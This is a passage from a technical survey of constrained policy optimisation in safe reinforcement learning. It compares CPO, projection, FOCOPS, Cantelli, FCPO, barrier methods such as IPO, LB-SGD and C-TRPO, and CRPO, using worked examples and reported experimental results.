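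The drawback is that CPO doesn't average out errors across updates, so an error in the latest cost measurement or in g_C directly affects its next step. A Lagrangian method's stored multiplier averages many noisy cost measurements.

### Recovery and line search

The last row of the table needs a different rule. Inside the trust region, the linearised cost can fall by at most √(2δs), which is 10 in this example. An excess of 12 is therefore too large to remove in one update, and the constrained problem has no solution. CPO then takes the recovery step

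x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹g_C,

which lowers the modelled cost as far as the trust region allows and ignores reward. Achiam and colleagues justify this as a limiting case: as the overlap between the trust region and the linearised feasible set shrinks to a point, the ordinary CPO step approaches the same direction.

CPO then runs a backtracking line search, which shortens the proposed step until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence, both estimated from samples, meet their limits. This can correct errors from linearising the surrogates. However, the search reuses the episodes from π_k, so it can't detect an unrepresentative sample or a change in the states the new policy will visit.

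### A worst case of 1,400

If π_{k+1} solves the trust-region problem exactly, before any linearisation, the bound becomes

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 1, the last term is 0.141 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The bound on the excess is therefore fourteen times the highest cost any policy could have. The original experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the term to about 5,600 but the highest possible cost only to 200. Guaranteeing an excess below 1 at γ = 0.99 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

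The theorem still shows how the error scales. For a fixed ε_C, making the trust region 100 times smaller reduces the bound on the excess cost to a tenth. The bound usually shrinks further, because ε_C also falls as the new policy approaches π_k. The excess is measured from the fixed limit d rather than from the cost of π_k, so it does not accumulate as it could with a moving limit. The bound applies even if π_k is infeasible, provided the update has a solution. The matching bound on lost return requires a feasible π_k, because its proof compares the new policy with staying at π_k.

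The dependence on 1/(1 − γ)² is a particular problem for long tasks. Agnihotri (2025) notes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that the performance difference lemma degenerates as γ approaches 1. The thesis develops ACPO, a trust-region method for average cost per step, whose bound depends instead on how the Markov chain induced by a policy mixes.

### Why CPO exceeds its limit in practice

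The theorem accounts only for the gap between the surrogate and the true cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists further errors from sampling, from the linear and quadratic approximations, and from the conjugate gradient method. These errors have a larger effect because the best step usually uses all the slack. Three rows of the table have a predicted cost of exactly 25, the limit, so about half of such updates would exceed it if the prediction errors were symmetric around zero.

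Sampling noise alone can cause a sizeable violation. With the standard error of about 5.5 from the earlier 30-episode example, a policy with a true cost of 25.5 may well have a measured cost of 20. CPO then calculates a slack of 5 and may take a step that raises the true cost to 30.5. A step that changes which states the robot visits adds a separate error, as in the earlier fork example.

The estimated slope of the constraint can also be wrong. Achiam and colleagues estimated advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which combines prediction errors from successive time steps and gives later ones less weight. In the harder tasks, giving later errors too much weight made the estimated cost gradient much too steep, and CPO took unsafe steps. A likely reason is that when the slope is overestimated, a small policy change appears to be enough to satisfy the constraint. Achiam and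 colleagues set the GAE parameter to 0.5 for cost in those tasks, compared with 0.95 for reward.

A randomly initialised network may also exceed the cost limit from the start. It can then take many updates to bring the cost within the limit, and every policy until then exceeds it.

As a remedy, Achiam and colleagues constrain an upper bound on the cost. During training, a small network learns to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and they add this probability to each step's cost. This builds in a safety margin and gives the algorithm a signal before a violation occurs. Barrier methods such as C-TRPO build the margin into the update instead.

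### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of simulated task. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a narrow strip across the middle. For a point mass, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip extends 2.5 to either side of the centre. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They used a point mass and a four-legged "ant" in both tasks, and a humanoid only in Circle.

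Each policy was a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and each update used 50,000 or 100,000 time steps of data. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 in point-mass Gather to 10 in the ant and humanoid versions of Circle. Results were averages over five seeds for the point mass and ten for the other agents.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" mainly compares CPO with a Lagrangian method that uses the same trust region and line search but has a stored multiplier. CPO kept the average cost almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks and approximately enforced the limit in the others. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected before that. In ant Circle, it was roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept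 the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its return.

Fixed penalties did worse. In ant Circle, policies trained with a penalty weight of 1 incurred very large costs, and those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn reward.

These results support setting the multiplier afresh, with some reservations. Achiam and colleagues tried only two step sizes for the stored multiplier and reported the better one, and PID control of the multiplier came later. Except in point-mass Gather, the main learning curves show the enlarged cost that CPO constrained, not the original cost. In a separate comparison, adding the predicted risk generally improved compliance with the original limit, though CPO without it was still close to feasible. Individual runs can also exceed the limit even when their average meets it.

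### Projection after the reward step

Several later methods keep CPO's surrogate constraint but change how the update satisfies it. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which first takes a TRPO step that ignores cost, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the linearised limit. PCPO does not need a separate recovery rule or a line search.

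In the two-parameter example, the TRPO step is always (0.6, 0.8), and the projection changes only the first number. If π_k costs 37, PCPO moves to (−1.2, 0.8), which has a predicted cost of 25 and loses 0.4 in return. CPO's recovery step loses 3 in return and still has a predicted cost of 27. However, PCPO's step has length 1.44, which takes it outside the trust region. When π_k costs exactly 25, PCPO gains 3.2 in return, compared with 4 for CPO, because the projection leaves part of the trust region unused.

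If π_k is feasible, PCPO has the same worst-case bounds as CPO. If π_k is infeasible, δ in those bounds becomes δ + c²/(2s), so the guarantee weakens as the excess cost c grows. The proofs assume that the feasible set is convex, which is generally not true for neural network policies.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on the Circle and Gather tasks and on two traffic problems, with five runs each. On average, PCPO had about 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and around 15% more reward. In point-mass Circle, it had 66 times less violation than CPO for the same reward.

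However, every method in this comparison used δ = 0.0001, one hundredth of CPO's original setting. This makes the largest cost reduction CPO can achieve in one recovery step ten times smaller, while PCPO's projection has no such cap. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how slowly CPO recovers. Zhang and colleagues also remark that PCPO's results do not consistently beat CPO's.

The policy met the cost limit more reliably when the projection measured distance directly in the parameters, but its reward improved more steadily when the projection used KL divergence. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference partly to H. The KL version also uses H to set the direction of the cost correction, so a poor estimate of H can misdirect the correction.

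### FOCOPS and CUP: avoiding the Fisher matrix

FOCOPS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, removes H and the approximations that depend on it. It poses the same constrained problem as CPO but searches over all possible policies, not just those the network can represent. For a feasible π_k, the solution has the explicit form

π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) × exp[(A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a))/κ],

where A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages under π_k. Suppose a shortcut has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, with κ = 1. At λ = 0, the formula multiplies the shortcut's probability by 2.7 before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. At λ = 0.5 the factor is 1, and at λ = 1 it is 0.37.

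The network then learns to imitate π* by ordinary gradient descent on the average KL divergence between them. States in which the new policy has already moved too far from π_k do not contribute to the gradient. CPO's worst-case bound applies to π* but not to the network's imperfect copy, which is the policy the agent runs.

In practice, FOCOPS also drops the one-off multiplier, because finding the exact λ and κ requires the rescaling factor in every state, which is often a high-dimensional integral. Zhang and colleagues instead fix κ by trial and error and adjust λ with the multiplier step of a Lagrangian method, capped at a chosen maximum. The exact derivative also contains the predicted change in cost from π_k to π*, but they set this term to zero because the two policies are close. In CPO, that term allows the update to respond to a violation before it happens. FOCOPS still outperformed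 CPO in their robot locomotion tests while approximately satisfying the constraints, so the simpler update may be worth losing this early response.

In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) object that CPO and PCPO have no theory for the error introduced by their linear and quadratic approximations. Their method, CUP, improves the policy and then projects it, as PCPO does, but optimises the nonconvex surrogates directly, using first-order methods for both steps. Its worst-case guarantee also allows some constraint violation, which depends on a parameter that penalises distance between the old and new policies.

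CPO's proof uses exact advantages, but implementations almost always use GAE. The CUP analysis extends the performance bounds to GAE, and setting the GAE parameter to zero recovers CPO's bound. For other values, the explicit error term grows with the number of states, so the bound gives little assurance about a robot with continuous states.

### Cantelli CPO: a limit on bad episodes

All these methods limit the average cost, even if the cost varies widely between episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that an episode's total cost C exceeds a threshold ℓ. Their method, Canary, is based on Cantelli's inequality. For a cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

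P(C − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²), for any t > 0.

Setting t = ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives a sufficient condition:

ℓ − μ ≥ σ√(1/ε − 1).

For ε = 0.02, the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold, which can be very conservative. The erratic robot from the earlier example, whose cost is either 0 or 100, has a mean cost of 25 and a standard deviation of about 43. Its cost never exceeds 100, yet the condition would require a threshold of at least 328.

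CPO's surrogates work for quantities that add up over time steps, but variance does not add up this way. Canary handles this by tracking y, the cost accumulated so far in the episode. Ignoring discounting, a new cost c raises the squared total by c² + 2yc. If each step in a hazard costs 1, the first adds 1 to the squared total and the twenty-first adds 41. With y in the state, Canary can estimate advantages for the squared cost and build a surrogate for the whole condition.

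The update linearises this condition and the limit μ ≤ ℓ around π_k. If it can't meet both inside the trust region, it restores the limit on the mean first and then the Cantelli condition. The violation bound has the same factor √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)² as CPO's, multiplied by terms that grow as ε shrinks, so the bound is no more useful numerically than CPO's.

Tangri and Calliess ran 30 seeds on each of three simulated tasks with ε = 0.02. They counted a seed as safe if its average violation probability over the second half of training was at most 2%. Canary was safe in 100% of seeds on an ant task with a limited battery, 87% on a navigation task and 87% on a small icy grid. CPO was safe in 0%, 0% and 7%, respectively. This version of CPO constrained the frequency of violations, recording a 1 for each episode over the threshold and a 0 otherwise, so the experiment did not test CPO with its usual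 limit on average cost.

Such a yes-or-no signal is very noisy when violations are rare, because the relative variance of its estimate grows as 1/p, where p is the violation probability. Canary's estimate doesn't get noisier in this way as ε shrinks, as long as most episodes incur some cost.

The extra safety came with lower reward. On the ant task, Canary earned 81, compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 for PPO without constraints. On the navigation task, a method that limits the average cost of the worst episodes matched Canary's 87% and earned 6.4 to its 4.0. Every seed on the ant and navigation tasks also ended with Canary's own Cantelli condition violated. Most were still safe because Cantelli's inequality overestimates the risk.

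### FCPO: a penalty that always leaves a solution

Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO) deals with infeasible starts by replacing CPO's hard constraint with a penalty. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, maximise

surrogate return − w × [surrogate cost − d]_+

inside the trust region, where w is a fixed weight. This problem has a solution for any π_k. The penalty is also exact: if CPO's problem has a solution and w is at least as large as its multiplier, both problems have the same solution.

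In the two-parameter example, when the current policy's cost is 30, any w above 0.53 gives the same step as CPO. When the cost is 37, CPO has to switch to its recovery step. With w = 5, the step is about (−1.00, 0.08), which is almost the recovery step but still moves slightly towards higher reward.

Sun and colleagues prove that, if w is large enough, violations never increase from one update to the next, whatever the initial policy. The proof is for a version that keeps the full worst-case corrections and would take the same tiny steps as the cautious form of CPO. The practical method replaces those corrections with a trust region. Its bound has the same last term as CPO's, plus any excess that the surrogate still predicts.

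FCPO solves the penalised problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers, which repeatedly updates the policy, the permitted excess and a multiplier in turn. The resulting weight on cost combines accumulated error, current error and predicted change, much like PID control. The policy update uses PPO's clipping and stops early if the KL divergence grows too large, so it enforces the trust region only approximately.

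FCPO's mean cost was within the limit of 25 on six of eight simulated tasks. It was 29.8 and 31.4 on the two goal-reaching tasks. Changing w from 5 to 40 made little difference on most tasks. The main results came from one training seed per task and ten evaluation seeds, so they give little information about variation between training runs.

The evaluation also removed the randomness from the policy's actions. On one task with a circular route, this raised the reward from about 47 during training to 96. A deterministic version of a policy can behave very differently from the random one whose cost the algorithm measured, and the bounds on π_{k+1} don't cover that change.

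## Barrier methods: keeping a distance from the limit

CPO's updates usually use all the slack in the constraint, so a small prediction error can cause a violation. Barrier methods increase the penalty on cost while the policy is still feasible, so the policy settles some distance inside the limit.

### The logarithmic barrier

The standard barrier uses the logarithm of the slack. The algorithm replaces the constrained problem with

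maximise J(π) + (1/t) log(d − J_C(π)),

where t is a positive number and a larger t means a weaker barrier. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the slack approaches zero. The gradient of this objective is

∇J − [1/(t × slack)] ∇J_C.

The expression in brackets weights the cost, as λ does in a Lagrangian method. It depends only on the current policy's slack, so it can rise before violations accumulate.

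| Slack | Weight on cost at t = 1 | Weight on cost at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

In the earlier two-route example, the correct weight is 1. The barrier gives that weight when the slack is 1/t, so at t = 1 training settles on a mixture of routes with a cost of 24 and a return of 19. The best feasible policy has a cost of 25 and a return of 20. More training doesn't close this gap, because the gradients of the reward and the barrier already cancel. Raising t to 10 narrows it, giving a cost of 24.9 and a return of 19.9.

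Raising t therefore reduces the loss, but Belouadah and colleagues point out that it also makes the gradient steeper near the limit. At t = 10, the weight doubles from 1 to 2 as the slack shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05. The robot's 30-episode cost estimate has a standard error of about 5.5, which is far too large to distinguish between these two policies.

Classical interior-point methods start with a small t and increase it in stages. The solutions for all values of t form a curve called the central path. In the two-route example, the curve runs from the pure detour at t = 0.1, where the slack is 10, and approaches the even mixture as t grows.

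A barrier also needs a feasible starting policy, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. With a slack of −1 and t = 1, applying the gradient formula anyway would give cost a weight of −1, which would reward the robot for spending more time in hazards.

### Interior-point policy optimization

*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) added this barrier to PPO. The method, interior-point policy optimization, runs π_k, estimates its advantages and cost, and takes a gradient step on PPO's clipped objective plus (1/t) log(d − J_C). It adds one such logarithm for each cost limit.

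They prove that the resulting loss is at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints. The loss in the two-route example equals this bound. However, the proof assumes that a point where the gradient is zero is a true optimum, which may not be true for a neural network. It also measures the loss in PPO's clipped objective rather than in the return.

The theorem also doesn't cover the intermediate policies during training. The barrier is infinite at the limit, but an update has a finite length and can take the policy past the limit. IPO keeps t fixed and has no rule that shortens the step when slack is low.

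Liu and colleagues tested IPO with ten seeds per task. IPO earned more reward than CPO, with lower constraint values, on point-mass versions of Gather (limit 0.1 bombs) and Circle (limit 5) and on a running task (limit 50). Part of the difference may come from the underlying algorithms, since IPO builds on PPO and CPO builds on TRPO.

With the limit in Gather raised to 1, CPO and IPO both earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts, but CPO's policy collected about 1 bomb per episode and IPO's about 0.25. The barrier's weight is never zero, so IPO kept lowering the cost even when it was already well below the limit.

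In this experiment, the randomly initialised policy collected about 0.8 bombs, which is feasible under a limit of 1 but far over the original limit of 0.1. The published algorithm has no recovery step for a policy that starts over the limit.

IPO was easier to tune than the Lagrangian baseline, which was sensitive to both the initial multiplier and its learning rate. In IPO, reward and cost both rose with t, so Liu and colleagues could find a suitable value by repeatedly halving the search range. On a real robot, though, each value tried would require its own training run, and values that were too large would cause violations.

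### Step sizes that depend on slack

A step-size rule can prevent the jump over the barrier. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) presents LB-SGD, which limits each step so that it uses up at most half of the remaining slack. A slack of 10 is then still at least 5 after one step and 2.5 after two, and it never reaches zero.

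The rule needs a smoothness constant M, which limits how quickly the slope of the cost can change. If a is the slope of the cost along the proposed step, a step of length x raises the cost by at most |a|x + Mx²/2. Any step with

x ≤ slack / (2|a| + √(M × slack))

keeps this increase below half the slack. With a = 2 and M = 10, the longest permitted step is 0.71 at a slack of 10, 0.14 at a slack of 1, and 0.02 at a slack of 0.1. A second cap keeps the step short enough for the barrier's gradient to remain a reliable guide.

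Because the true slack and slope are unknown, LB-SGD uses a cautious lower estimate of the slack and a cautious upper estimate of the slope. If π_k has a measured slack of 5 with a standard error of 5.5, the lower estimate may be negative, and then no step can be shown to be safe without more data.

Estimating the barrier's gradient accurately takes much more data near the limit. The gradient contains 1/slack, so an error e in the slack changes it by roughly e/slack². To keep the gradient equally accurate, e must shrink in proportion to slack². Since e is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, the number of episodes must grow as 1/slack⁴, so halving the slack requires 16 times as many.

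Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every policy in the run is feasible. This is anytime safety, apart from that small chance of failure. The proof requires:

- a starting policy with known positive slack
- known bounds on smoothness and measurement noise
- a direction, at every point near the limit, in which the cost falls at no less than some minimum rate

The last condition allows the barrier to push the policy back before the slack becomes too small to measure.

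LB-SGD reaches an approximate KKT point with error ε after a number of measurements proportional to 1/ε⁷. It makes about 1/ε³ updates, with about 1/ε⁴ measurements for each. Reducing the error tenfold can therefore take ten million times as many measurements. Without constraints, the best possible worst-case rate for a comparable problem is 1/ε⁴, and Usmanova and colleagues attribute the additional factor of 1/ε³ to the safety requirement.

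The synthetic tests comparing LB-SGD with SafeOpt, which fits a statistical model to the objective and constraints, had only two to four parameters. On a four-parameter quadratic problem, LB-SGD took 0.8 seconds and a faster variant of SafeOpt took 213 seconds. However, LB-SGD looks only for a local optimum, whereas SafeOpt searches for a global one. In these tests, LB-SGD replaced any measured slack that was negative or close to zero with a small positive constant. This avoids a numerical failure but differs from the version analyzed in the proof.

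### The guarantee for reinforcement learning

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) applies LB-SGD to CMDPs. The method estimates the cost and its gradient from complete runs of π_k, and needs neither a simulator that can start in any chosen state nor a stored multiplier.

With the barrier method, every policy is provably feasible with high probability, and the last one is provably close to the global optimum. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. A leading Lagrangian method needs about 1/ε⁴ samples but guarantees only zero violation on average over the run. At ε = 0.1, requiring every policy to be feasible therefore takes about 100 times as much data, ignoring constants.

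The stronger optimality result also requires a rich enough policy class, since any approximation error adds to the final loss. In addition, the policy must remain sufficiently random. Common policies for discrete actions lose this randomness as they approach a deterministic choice, although restricting their parameters can prevent this.

The guarantee is hard to use because its constants are so large. The smoothness constant in the theorem is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, it is 20,000 even if the relevant derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities are at most 1. With a discounted slack of 0.5, the step length can then be at most 0.005. The sample bound for one constraint also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)²², which is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99. The theorem shows how the data requirement scales with ε, but it gives no practical estimate of how long to train a robot.

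In a gridworld experiment, Ni and Kamgarpour compared LB-SGD with IPO and with the regularised Lagrangian method of Ding, Wei and colleagues. All three kept their policies feasible, but IPO and the Lagrangian method needed manual tuning of the step size. LB-SGD also found the optimal policy with fewer samples than the Lagrangian method, whose proven sample requirement grows as 1/ε¹⁴. As the theory predicts, LB-SGD needed larger batches near the limit.

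### C-TRPO: a barrier inside the trust region

C-TRPO puts the barrier in the trust region and leaves the reward objective unchanged. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, restate this earlier method of theirs as

maximise the surrogate return subject to KL + βD_B ≤ δ,

where KL is the average divergence from π_k and β sets the strength of the barrier. Let u be the predicted increase in cost divided by the current slack. The barrier term is then

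D_B = −u − log(1 − u).

The barrier term in C-TRPO's divergence is zero if the predicted cost stays the same, 0.19 if the update would use half the slack between the current cost and the limit, and infinite if it would use all of it. CPO allows any update in the trust region whose predicted cost is within the limit, while C-TRPO reshapes the region so that the predicted cost never reaches the limit.

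With δ = 0.01 and β = 1, an update can use at most about 13% of the slack. It can raise the predicted cost by at most 0.67 when the slack is 5, and by at most 0.067 when the slack is 0.5. The predicted cost can approach the limit over many updates without crossing it.

Unlike a fixed barrier, this one doesn't cause a permanent loss. D_B measures change from π_k, so its value and gradient are both zero at π_k, and C-TRPO can still make a small change that improves the return and keeps the policy feasible. With very small steps and exact measurements, its policies follow the central path as if t were rising during training, so they can keep moving closer to the limit.

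If the predicted costs are correct, the trust region contains only safe policies. In practice, C-TRPO uses the same surrogate cost as CPO, and a policy inside the region can exceed the limit if this surrogate is wrong. The barrier leaves some room for such errors, but that room shrinks as the slack does.

D_B also slows movement away from the limit. With the same settings, one update can increase the slack by at most about 15%, so a policy with a slack of 0.1 can only move away slowly. If π_k is already infeasible, D_B is undefined. C-TRPO then minimises cost without regard to reward until the cost is somewhat below the limit, and then resumes normal updates.

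### Central Path PPO

C-TRPO inherits the expensive update of TRPO. Central Path PPO, or C3PO, approximates it with PPO's clipped objective and a penalty on the predicted increase in cost:

κ × [predicted increase − min(b, wb)]_+.

Here b is the slack of π_k, w is a fraction between 0 and 1, and κ is the weight of the penalty. The experiments used w = 0.05 and κ = 30. With a slack of 5, an update can raise the predicted cost by 0.25 without penalty. If π_k exceeds the limit by 5, b is −5, and the penalty applies until the update is predicted to remove the whole excess. C3PO can therefore start from an infeasible policy without a separate recovery rule.

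For increases in cost, a suitable w gives the same bound as C-TRPO's barrier term. The penalty doesn't apply to decreases, so C3PO also avoids the slow retreat. Like FCPO's penalty, C3PO's penalty is exact under the proof's conditions if κ is large enough. With a neural network and clipping, the penalty only discourages larger increases.

Milosevic and colleagues trained both methods for 10 million steps on eight simulated tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the average results at the end of training.

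| Task | C-TRPO reward | C-TRPO cost | C3PO reward | C3PO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,019 | 13.2 | 3,043 | 15.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,841 | 12.1 | 2,458 | 13.3 |
| Humanoid | 5,746 | 12.2 | 5,389 | 1.2 |
| Hopper | 1,621 | 17.7 | 1,674 | 9.9 |
| CarButton | 1.1 | 34.0 | 2.3 | 53.4 |
| PointGoal | 19.3 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 37.9 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.5 | 20.2 | 25.9 | 5.0 |
| PointPush | 1.0 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 20.2 |

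Each method met the limit on six tasks. C-TRPO slightly exceeded it on PointPush, but C3PO's average cost on CarButton was more than twice the limit. Prediction errors are a likely cause, since an allowance of 5% of the slack gives little protection if the error in the cost estimate is larger than the slack.

### Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier that continues past the limit. The method shares the acronym PCPO with Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization, so a result labelled "PCPO" may belong to either.

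The proactive method uses the ordinary logarithmic barrier, with τ in place of t, until the slack falls to 1/τ². Below that, it uses a straight line with the barrier's slope at that point. The weight on the predicted cost is therefore 1/(τ × slack) down to a slack of 1/τ², and τ below it. At the default τ = 20, the weight rises from 0.05 at a slack of 1 to 20 at a slack of 0.0025.

The straight line keeps the penalty defined for infeasible policies and its gradient finite, but it also removes the hard barrier. If each additional unit of cost gains more than τ in reward, training can settle above the limit, as it can with any fixed penalty.

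Near the limit, the method adds a bonus to the reward for actions that strongly affect the cost. The stated aim is to encourage exploration that stays feasible. As written, however, the bonus depends on the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that greatly increases the cost gets as large a bonus as one that greatly reduces it. With the barrier alone, the bound on the final loss is m/τ, and the bonus adds another term to it.

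Yang and colleagues state that the method accumulates fewer violations than Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without limit during training. Their proof does not establish this, because it compares lower bounds on how much each method improves its own objective, and a larger guaranteed improvement in one objective doesn't imply a lower cost.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added IPO to the comparison in the conference version of their paper. They used six seeds on four speed-limited robot tasks and set each cost limit to half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO policy.

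| Task and limit | IPO return | IPO cost | Proactive return | Proactive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,096 | 247 | 1,342 | 239 |
| Walker, 333 | 3,138 | 344 | 3,572 | 313 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,966 | 505 | 3,752 | 449 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,835 | 476 | 3,747 | 432 |

IPO exceeded three of the four limits, which confirms that a logarithm in the objective doesn't by itself keep a policy within its limit. The proactive method met all four. In the preprint's tests of its trained policies on ten new random seeds, the average cost was slightly over the limit on Hopper (252.5) and Ant (465.9).

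### The price of keeping a distance

A strong, fixed barrier sacrifices reward by leaving part of the cost limit unused, which is a common objection to barrier methods. But the loss can be small. The proactive method also has a fixed barrier, and its final policies in the table used between 94% and 97% of their limits. In the preprint, raising τ increased both reward and cost, so a designer can choose how much of the limit to leave unused.

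The receding barriers kept costs further below the limit, often without losing much reward. On Ant, C-TRPO had about half the cost of CPO and earned 3% less reward. C3PO was more conservative on some tasks. On RacecarCircle, its cost was only a fifth of the limit, and it earned 12% less reward than C-TRPO, which also met the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues go further and argue that keeping a distance early in training can improve the final reward. With a neural network, a policy that reaches the limit early may get stuck at a poor local optimum there, while one that stays inside has more freedom to find a better route. They support this with learning curves that they describe as hand-picked. Their clearest result in the full comparison is on PointPush, where C3PO earned 4.5 and no other method earned more than 1.1. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since it comes from five seeds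 with a reported spread of 2.6.

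## CRPO: switching between reward steps and cost steps

Each update in constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) either raises the return or lowers the cost, ignoring the other, whereas barrier methods weigh reward against cost in every update. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, present it as a primal method, which updates only the policy and keeps no multiplier from one update to the next.

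### The algorithm on two routes

Each iteration has three steps:

1. Estimate the action values of π_k for the reward and for each cost.
2. Use them to estimate J_C(π_k), and compare it with d plus a small tolerance.
3. If the estimate passes, add π_k to a set of accepted policies and take one step that raises J. If it fails, take one step that lowers J_C.

When there are several limits, CRPO takes a reward step only if every cost passes its check. Otherwise it takes a step to lower any one of the costs that failed. Both kinds of step can use ordinary methods such as TRPO or PPO. At the end, CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from the accepted set.

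In the earlier two-route example, a robot that takes the shortcut with probability p has a return of 10 + 20p and a cost of 15 + 20p. Suppose each reward step multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 1.5 and each cost step divides them by 1.5. With a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 0.5, a policy passes if its cost is at most 25.5.

| Policy | p | Return | Cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_0 | 0.33 | 16.7 | 21.7 | reward |
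| π_1 | 0.43 | 18.6 | 23.6 | reward |
| π_2 | 0.53 | 20.6 | 25.6 | cost |
| π_3 | 0.43 | 18.6 | 23.6 | reward |
| π_4 | 0.53 | 20.6 | 25.6 | cost |

The run continues to alternate, so about half of its policies exceed the limit. The accepted set fills with copies of π_1, which has a return of 18.6, compared with 20 for the best feasible policy. Smaller steps would reduce both the oscillation and this gap in return. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps also acts as a multiplier. One cost step for every reward step corresponds to λ = 1, the correct value in this example.

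Even a small tolerance can affect whether the returned policy is feasible. If the tolerance were 1, π_2 would pass, and the run would end up alternating between costs of 25.6 and 27.6. No policy after π_1 would be feasible, and the returned policy would almost certainly have a cost of 25.6.

### The convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues analyse CRPO with natural policy gradient steps, which multiply each action's probability by an exponential function of its estimated value. For a table of action probabilities with S states and A actions, they prove that after T iterations the returned policy's expected loss of return and its expected excess cost are both at most proportional to

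√(SA) / [(1 − γ)^1.5 √T].

The expectation is over the random draw from the accepted set. The result holds with high probability from any starting policy, feasible or not, if the step size and the tolerance both shrink as 1/√T. It also requires accurate action values, and estimating them takes roughly T learning steps per iteration. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² iterations and 1/ε⁴ learning steps in total.

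The proof tracks the KL divergence from an optimal feasible policy π* to the current policy π_k. A reward step reduces this divergence roughly in proportion to how far the return of π_k falls below that of π*. A cost step reduces it in proportion to how far the cost of π_k exceeds that of π*. This excess is at least the tolerance, because π_k failed the test and π* is feasible. Each step also adds an error proportional to the square of the step size, and the tolerance has to be large enough to outweigh it. Since the divergence cannot fall below zero, cost steps cannot take up the whole run. Either CRPO accepts many policies and their average return is at most slightly below that of π*, or the accepted policies are at least as good as π* on average.

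This bound is also uninformative until T is large. With 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.99, it is 20,000/√T, ignoring constants. If costs are at most 1 per step, the highest possible discounted total is 100, and the bound exceeds that until T passes 40,000.

A second theorem covers policies built on a two-layer neural network. It adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/width^(1/8), so halving this error takes a network with 256 times as many units. The rest of the bound on excess cost shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, whereas the proven rate for the Lagrangian method that Xu and colleagues compare with CRPO is 1/T^(1/4). Halving this part of the bound therefore takes 4 times as many iterations with CRPO and 16 times as many with the Lagrangian method.

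### Accepted policies and training policies

Every accepted policy passed the test, so its cost exceeds the limit by at most the tolerance, apart from estimation error. The guarantee on return is weaker because it covers only the average over the accepted policies, and one drawn at random may be an early, conservative policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) instead analyses the last policy of dual and primal-dual methods.

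Neither guarantee covers the policies that failed. The robot had to run them before the algorithm could reject them, and the theorem does not separately bound their cost. If π_0 is infeasible, a run may begin with a long series of these policies. CRPO therefore does not have anytime safety, even when the policy it returns is good.

Noise also makes the test less reliable. With the earlier standard error of 5.5, a policy with a true cost of 30 would have an estimated cost below the threshold of 25.5 about one time in five. CRPO would then add that policy to the accepted set and take a reward step.

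### CRPO and Lagrangian training

CRPO responds to a violation at the next update, whereas the Lagrangian method in the two-route example needed ten unsafe measurements to respond. Xu and colleagues add that the multiplier's delay can keep a policy too cautious after its cost has fallen below the limit. CRPO has no multiplier to initialise and no multiplier step size to tune.

However, CRPO's reward steps ignore cost even when π_k is right at the limit. In the two-parameter example used for CPO, when π_k has a cost of exactly 25, CPO moves along the limit and increases the return by 4. A CRPO reward step of the same length increases the return by 5 but raises the cost to 31. The cost step that follows reduces the return by 3 and lowers the cost to 21. If the gradients stay the same, the policy costs cycle through 25, 31, 21, 27, 17, 23, 29, 19 and back to 25. Over these eight updates, the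 return increases by 16 with CRPO and by 32 with CPO. Shorter steps make the cost swings smaller, but CRPO still progresses half as fast as CPO.

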